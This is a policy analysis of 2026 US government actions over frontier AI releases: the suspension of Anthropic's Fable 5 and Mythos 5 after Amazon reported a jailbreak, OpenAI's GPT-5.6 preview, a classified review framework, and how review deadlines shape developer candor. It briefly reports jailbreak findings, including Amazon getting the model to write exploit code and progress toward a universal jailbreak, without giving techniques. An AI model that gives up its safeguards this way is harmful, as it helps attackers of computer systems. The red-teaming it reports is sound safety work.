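Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong to a class of Anthropic models that are unusually good at hacking. In April, Anthropic gave the first of these models only to selected organizations, warning that it was too risky to distribute widely. On June 9, the company launched a successor in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, redirected most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

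Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). US officials had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The lack of objection gave Anthropic no protection, unlike in EU merger review, where a merger is deemed approved if the European Commission misses its deadline to decide.

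On June 11 Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Axios could not explain why Amazon would do Anthropic so much damage.

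Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A formal directive followed at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

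Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, but gave no date. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners included more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

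In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The White House had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded.

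Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend staff to the government's testers, and quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks. These promises commit Anthropic to disclosing more, at least to the government. But it didn't specify how many days of access it would give or whether it would delay a model's release until the testers had finished.

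### Whether Anthropic's disclosures played a part

Amazon's report was the immediate cause of the restrictions. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic's own disclosures prompted the restrictions.

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, included one finding that could have worried officials. UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. A universal jailbreak lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, which is much more serious than what Amazon reported. But neither Anthropic nor the officials who spoke to Axios connected this disclosure with the directive that came three days later.

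Anthropic's openness in April about its model's hacking skills may have indirectly drawn more attention to the company in June. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Even if Anthropic had said less, it could not have stayed unnoticed for long, because about 200 firms were using Mythos by June.

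Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. The government hasn't published a rebuttal, but a source familiar with its thinking told Axios the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

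Which side is right affects how candid developers have reason to be. If officials were reacting to the jailbreak itself, developers have a reason not to disclose small flaws, which every model has. A developer that reports a flaw and promptly fixes it has less to fear if officials were reacting to Anthropic's response.

Suppose a developer finds a minor jailbreak that it can't fully fix before launch, and that an 18-day shutdown would cost it $360 million (at the $20 million a day used earlier). If reporting the jailbreak carries a 10% risk of a shutdown, reporting costs $36 million on average. If the developer stays silent, there is a 50% chance that an outsider reports the jailbreak instead. If the outsider's report carries the same 10% risk of a shutdown, silence costs only $18 million on average. But if that risk is 30%, silence costs $54 million. In this example, reporting is cheaper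 whenever a shutdown is more than twice as likely after an outsider's report as after the developer's own.

A developer can't do this calculation if it has no idea how officials will judge a flaw. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The companies would use the scores only to guide their own responses. If officials also adopted the scale and tied their responses to it, developers would know roughly what consequences to expect from reporting a flaw.

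### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the Trump administration since before Fable 5 went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

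On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the limited release. He also spoke that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", according to The Information.

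The preview opened on June 26. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and the company announced a public launch for July 9, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as Altman had hoped.

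Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying "no such permission is required or granted." *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary and said that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and lose its product the same day, so it had good reason to treat this request as more than a suggestion.

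OpenAI disclosed different things at different stages.

| Stage | Audience | What OpenAI disclosed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 26 | The government | Its release plans and a preview of the model's capabilities |
| June 26 | The public | A system card with safety evaluations, and selected benchmark results |
| June 26 to early July | CAISI | Access for further tests, with OpenAI experts on hand |
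| General release | The public | A promised larger set of evaluation results |

The public material in June included some unwelcome findings. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged it below the "Critical" level for hacking set out in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* concedes that such thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model. The post also reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, but not how many were found.

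A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, so its candor may have contributed to the request. But the capability would have been hard to conceal because OpenAI was also advertising it. In the launch post, OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Anthropic's first Mythos model on a hacking benchmark while using about a third as much output. Developers have much less commercial reason to mention weaknesses in their safeguards.

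The executive order would not have given OpenAI a firm launch date even if the framework had already existed. The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and they got GPT-5.6 on June 26. CAISI continued testing after that, in a stage for which the order sets no time limit.

### The developers' complaints, and the missing comparison

OpenAI objected that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a general release, but it didn't want this kind of review to become the "long-term default" and asked for a repeatable process. Anthropic objected to the standard of evidence, arguing that if narrow jailbreaks were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model. It still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but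 through a transparent process set out in law.

Others worried about favoritism. Dean Ball, who with Frazier proposed two or three weeks of CAISI testing, called the situation an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Roytburg and Nolan also reported that critics feared the government could use an informal system, with no published criteria or appeals, to decide which companies reach the market. A developer that fears this has a reason to please officials, and could become more open with them or just more careful about what it puts in writing.

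These are credible complaints about delay and unpredictability. In their public objections, the companies don't mention any effect on their own testing, and any effect was probably small. OpenAI had spent several weeks testing and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview, and Anthropic had launched before the government acted. Neither company could have planned most of its tests around a review it didn't know was coming.

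An effect on testing would be more likely in models whose tests the companies planned after June. But Anthropic's new commitments, the government's framework and further voluntary pledges all arrived within a few months, so their effects would be hard to separate. Neither company had a fixed review window, so the two cases also can't show what either would have tested or reported under one. Comparing OpenAI's June results with the larger set it promised for general release could at least show whether it added anything unfavorable after the wait.

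### A framework that nobody can read

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. It gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen the final version. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified but was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported.

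One advantage of secret thresholds is that developers can't train a model to score just below them. The order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, so they don't have to guess entirely. But a developer can't aim for a standard of proof it hasn't seen, and in Escudé's model that standard largely determines how hard the developer tests. Smaller companies that never saw the draft are probably at the greatest disadvantage. Even with a strict 30-day limit, they would not know when the period started or what could extend it.

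Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued four government bodies on September 1 to obtain the framework, the legal basis for it and the names of the participating companies. The suit seeks to enforce a records request the group made in August, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except the names of two officials involved. The group's lead lawyer expected to agree on a schedule for further releases, but the classified thresholds might stay secret even if the group wins completely.

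UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, was reportedly losing access to new models by September. Outsiders can't check whether the framework had anything to do with this, because its text is secret.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29. The December pledge to hire outside auditors puts part of the accord into practice. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither the accord nor the pledge sets a deadline for finishing a review.

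### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks, longer than the Fable 5 restrictions and the GPT-5.6 preview combined. He said the filters meant to stop misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

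This is a clear example of a developer publicly admitting a weakness in its safeguards before launch. But Anthropic had chosen the delay itself, so the admission didn't expose it to a longer review. The company also had something to gain, because Amodei was calling for laws to slow AI development and hoped other companies would follow. A developer that wants to launch next week and expects a reviewer to delay the launch if it admits a problem faces very different incentives.

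At the same time, Anthropic gave outsiders more access. Testers from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. This should make it easier for them to notice if Anthropic skipped a test or left out a result, however long the final review is.

Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also suggested that the company would not stand by while competitors passed it. The end date may therefore depend on both how well the filters work and what other developers release.

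## Do deadlines on reviewers make developers more candid?

After the open-ended waits of June 2026, a deadline on reviewers is an obvious reform to consider. A developer that knows when its review will end should lose less by reporting a danger, have less to fear from a reviewer who keeps asking for more, and feel safer submitting its model early. These benefits are plausible, but each also requires rules beyond the deadline itself.

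### When a deadline makes bad news cheaper

In the earlier worked example, reporting a danger cost the developer $600 million because it added 30 days to the review. A 30-day deadline for the whole review does not necessarily remove this cost, because the reviewer can still finish sooner when no danger is reported. Suppose the reviewer clears a model with no reported problems on day 10 but uses all 30 days when a danger is reported. Reporting the danger then adds 20 days to the review, which costs the developer $400 million. The developer in that example stopped testing once the extension exceeded 7.5 days, so it would still do better not to test.

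The reviewer could instead hold every model for the full 30 days, to avoid penalizing developers who have a danger to report. If nine models in ten have nothing to report, those nine would wait an extra 180 days in total, at a cost of $3.6 billion. A cheaper compromise would be to hold every model for 15 days and add at most five more if there is a danger. The nine harmless models would then wait an extra 45 days in total, and the extension would be short enough that developers would still test.

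Making all reviews equally long doesn't make developers more candid if the reviewer can refuse permission. If reporting a danger raises the chance of a refusal by ten percentage points, and a refusal delays the developer by 60 days, the report costs the developer $120 million on average.

A deadline can also make it safer for a developer to stay silent if it rushes the reviewer. Deadlines may have rushed reviewers at the FDA, where approvals bunched before the deadlines. In the earlier example, the developer tested only if the reviewer had more than a 45% chance of finding the danger on its own. A deadline that cut that chance from 60% to 30% would stop the developer from testing, unless it also shortened the extension for reporting a danger.

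### Reviewers who hold out for more

A reviewer that can keep a product off the market can demand concessions the law doesn't require, because the company loses money every day it argues. Economists call this hold-up. If a developer expects hold-up, it will be careful about what it volunteers, since each weakness it admits gives the reviewer something to bargain with.

US phone companies had this complaint about the towns and cities that issue permits for antennas. In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, gave local governments 90 days to decide on adding an antenna to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. If they missed the deadline, the company could sue, and the court would presume that the delay was unreasonable. In 2014 the FCC gave local governments 60 days to decide on modest changes to existing sites, after which the company could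 treat the permit as granted if there was no decision. In 2018 the FCC set deadlines of 60 and 90 days for small antennas, such as those on lampposts, but declined to make approval automatic.

The FCC thus used deemed approval only for the easiest cases. Congress had already required local governments to approve those modest changes, so the automatic permit only gave a company an approval it was already entitled to. Similarly, an AI law might allow deemed clearance for a small update to a model that reviewers already know. If reviewers missed the deadline for a much more capable model, the developer could instead ask a court to order a decision.

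A deadline may lead reviewers to refuse applications they would otherwise have delayed. Federal law makes this harder for local governments by requiring them to refuse antenna applications in writing and support each refusal with substantial evidence. But a company that expects a refusal on day 90 may still agree to an extension, much as merging companies sign timing agreements to avoid a lawsuit. A safety reviewer with the power to block an AI release could get extra time in the same way.

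The antenna rules are poor evidence about candor because applicants can conceal little. A permit application mostly concerns the equipment's size, location and appearance, which officials can check. Officials also cannot refuse a permit over the health effects of radio emissions that meet federal limits.

Deadlines with no automatic consequence often fail to give anyone a known end date. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, according to *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025). On average, agencies finished 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant rules. The Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for 256 of 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act. Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines across the federal government.

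Writing a regulation takes much more work than reviewing one model, and the agencies might have been even later without deadlines. Still, a developer that knew these figures would be unwise to plan a launch around a statutory date unless missing that date had some consequence.

Wu doubts that penalties help when an agency is short of resources, because the agency can meet one deadline only by neglecting other work. Wu would instead reward punctual agencies by relaxing court review of their rules. This seems unwise for AI, since developers that suspect favoritism have the greatest need for court review.

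All of this research is about speed. Gersen and O'Connell's figures cover rules that agencies write themselves, so there are no applicants whose honesty could be measured. No published study appears to compare what applicants knew with what they told reviewers, before and after a review deadline took effect.

### Filing early, and filing into a queue

Early submission lets reviewers raise problems while the developer can still fix them easily. But OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 and then had to limit its launch, and other developers who saw this may prefer to submit late. A known end date for the review would reduce their worry that the same could happen to them.

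A deadline on reviewers would also give developers a reason to start the review period with a half-trained model and keep training it during the review. Reviewers can manipulate the start too, as in EU merger control, where most of the discussion may take place before the formal filing that starts the review period.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a neat way to fix the starting point. The developer files a hash with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the clock starts then. If the developer releases a different model, the fingerprints won't match. The proposal is for a minimum wait before a company uses a new model internally, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, but the same method could work for outside reviews. It would need an exception for safety repairs. Otherwise a developer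 that fixed a danger would have to start again, while one that left it alone would launch on time.

Developers can also choose when to file. Suppose a reviewer can examine two models at once and needs 20 days for each. If four arrive on the same day, the reviewer finishes two by day 20 and would finish the others on day 40. With deemed clearance on day 30, the last two developers can release their models after half a review. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to file when its rivals do, because its model may end up near the back of the queue.

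Deemed clearance may suit the reviewer as well. Wu points out that punishing a late agency by taking away its power to act would be counterproductive, because an agency that never wanted the task could escape it by being slow. An AI reviewer under political pressure to let a model through could likewise let the deadline pass without any official having to sign an approval.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Amodei propose

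OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a deadline for reviewers. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) relies on penalties and a power to block releases. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds a minimum wait for developers. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but no waiting period.

| Proposal or law | Required wait | Power to block a release | When time runs out |
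|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Until CAISI finishes its evaluation, up to a limit that Congress would set | None | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | None | A government agency, possibly only through a court | No review deadline |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before the model helps build stronger ones | The government, through a defined process | The developer may use the model for that research, unless an agency has extended the wait |
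| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None | None | No review deadline |

OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. The evaluation would have a deadline, but OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

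Under this plan, a developer could report a danger without risking a delay beyond the deadline. If CAISI also took the full time over harmless models, the review would take the same time whatever the developer reported. Reporting a danger could still hurt the developer, because it might appear in findings that the developer has to publish. OpenAI doesn't explain what a developer must publish if CAISI hasn't finished by the deadline, so a developer that expects bad findings could benefit from a late evaluation. The plan also doesn't mention pausing the deadline, so the review period might continue while CAISI waited for the developer to answer its questions.

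Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's plan, objects that the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She also argues that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release it warns against, and that liability after a catastrophe can't undo it. Khan would either fund CAISI well enough to keep up or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension. She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to let one government office decide whether a company can release a model to the public. Her objection to automatic release is convincing, especially because a developer can help create the overload by timing its submission.

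Anthropic's framework sets no deadline for a review, though it sets other time limits, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days and publishing a risk report every six months. But the government could act if an independent evaluator had not had "sufficient time and/or access". Possible remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

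A developer would have to guess how much time was sufficient, and would probably need to allow more after a worrying result. Under one of the framework's options, the agency could act when the developer's own risk assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, which gives the developer a reason to write a milder one. Anthropic tries to counter this by banning misleading statements and letting the evaluator see the unredacted report and publish any disagreement. That might work well if the evaluator had enough time, but the framework doesn't specify how much.

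A later Anthropic draft that Politico obtained would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A high threshold makes it safer for developers to report lesser dangers, but it also gives a developer whose honest estimate is 55 deaths a strong reason to look for assumptions that lower it to 45.

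In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airplanes, which need to pass safety tests before they fly. His November proposal keeps mandatory testing and a power to block, and adds a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model may not help improve future ones. This period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially, according to the passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself.

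This wait binds the developer and sets no deadline for a reviewer. It encourages candor in one respect, because the initial wait is the same length whether the model's tests go well or badly. But the agency can lengthen the wait, which could make it depend on the results. And since the rule covers only significantly more capable models, a developer could avoid the wait by testing its model weakly and reporting a modest score. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, so a developer could gain a lot by avoiding it. annawang proposes penalizing developers that wrongly claim a model isn't covered, but it would be difficult to prove that a low score came from weak testing.

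SB 53 requires large developers to disclose safety information but doesn't delay their releases. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That would be too small to deter a developer from hiding a result that could cause a $600 million delay, but the report doesn't delay release under SB 53, so a smaller penalty may be enough. The law's weakness is that it doesn't require an outside reviewer to test the model before release and gives developers a good deal of freedom to choose their own tests, so a developer can comply without looking very hard for risks.

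According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York also requires developers to publish frameworks and system cards. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working test methods, nothing functional would replace the state duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were already considering a draft that would override state AI laws. To protect candor, it would be safer to keep the disclosure duties in force while Congress experiments with deadlines.

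### Rules for starting, stopping and ending the clock

A review needs a completeness check, but the reviewer shouldn't be able to use it to gain time after reading something alarming. The FCC's antenna rules handle this sensibly. For most applications, a local government has 30 days to list what is missing, and doing so stops the clock until the company replies. If the reply is inadequate, officials can stop the clock again, but only over items on the original list. In an AI safety review, the reviewer could have three working days to make this list. The developer's file should cover abandoned and failed tests as well as successful ones. Khan suggests that developers give the regulator a confidential, unredacted version of their public reports, which would make gaps easier to spot.

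The review clock should stop when the developer is at fault, but not when it reports bad news. If the developer takes six days to answer a question, the clock stops for six days. If the developer lied, the clock could restart from zero. If a reviewer discovers on day 25 of a 30-day review that the developer has concealed a danger, a restart moves the release from day 30 to day 55 and costs the developer $500 million. If developers that report the same danger get an extension of at most five days, reporting it costs them no more than $100 million. The reviewer would have to distinguish lies from honest tests that missed something, or developers would stop answering questions whenever they were unsure.

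An extension for a reported danger should last only as long as it takes to check the repair. It should also be available only once, like the FDA's extension for major amendments, because a five-day cap does little to limit the review if the reviewer can keep asking for five more days.

Khan's time-limited extension would solve the queue problem in the earlier example, where the reviewer needs ten more days to finish all four models. But if four models keep arriving every 30 days and the reviewer can finish only three in that time, the backlog grows by one each time, and eventually any fixed extension will be too short. Automatic refusal would be no better, since a slow reviewer could then block a model without giving a reason.

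More reviewers would reduce both haste and overload. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks CAISI would mainly lack expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. In the worked example, a single developer loses $100 million in five days of delay. Developers might therefore be willing to pay fees for faster reviews, as drug companies do, although CAISI would then depend on money from the companies it tests.

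Penalties for concealment discovered later should be introduced after these other rules, because penalties can discourage testing while disclosure still adds 30 days. In the earlier example, with a five-day extension, a penalty of just over $500 million was needed to deter concealment. OpenAI and Anthropic both want protection for whistleblowers. If that protection doubled the chance of discovery to 40%, a penalty of a little over $250 million would be enough.

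Clearance should not protect a developer that lied to get it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability for harm. This is particularly important under deemed clearance, where a developer may have permission only because reviewers did not finish reading its file before the deadline.

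### A danger found on day 20

Suppose a developer is 20 days into a 30-day review when its staff discover that the model can help attack a city's water system. The developer can build a filter in eight days. If it tells the reviewers immediately, they can prepare their tests while it builds the filter, then check the filter in four days, finishing on day 32. If the developer says nothing, it can release the model on day 30 with a filter that no outsider has tested. As before, each day of delay costs $20 million, and there is a 20% chance that somebody later discovers the concealment.

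| Design | What happens if the developer reports the danger on day 20 | Cost of the delay | Penalty needed to make concealment unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed clearance on day 30, with no power to block or extend | Release on day 30, with the check half finished | None | None |
| No deadline; the reviewer decides when to stop | Release expected on day 60, after a full check | $600 million | Over $3 billion |
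| 30 days, plus one extension of up to five days to check a repair | Release on day 32, after a full check | $40 million | Over $200 million |

The first design encourages candor the most if the developer cares only about delay. But if publishing the danger would cost the developer $50 million in sales, each design needs another $250 million in penalties, and even the first no longer works without a penalty. The first design also wastes some of the benefit of candor, because the reviewers learn of the danger in time but can't finish checking the filter.

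In the second design, the developer might never find the danger. If it expects to have to disclose whatever it learns, further testing during the review loses it $45 million on average, based on the earlier figures for the cost of a test and the value of a repair. Testing is worth $15 million in the first design and $11 million in the design with a capped extension.

The capped extension also rewards prompt reporting. If the developer waits until the filter is ready on day 28 to report the danger, the reviewers start unprepared and need seven days. The release then moves to day 35, so keeping quiet for eight days costs the developer an extra $60 million.

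But if the filter has a 10% chance of failing its test, and the reviewer could then block the model for another 30 days, the expected cost of reporting rises from $40 million to $100 million. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $500 million, though testing would still be worth $5 million to the developer. Removing the reviewer's power to block the model would reduce the cost of reporting, but the developer could then release a model whose filter was known not to work. For a danger of this kind, the higher penalty seems better.

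The capped extension works only if the reviewers are free on day 28. If they are busy with a rival's model, the filter may still be untested on day 35. A court could then decide within a few days whether to allow the release, and the developer's own report of the danger would be part of the evidence.
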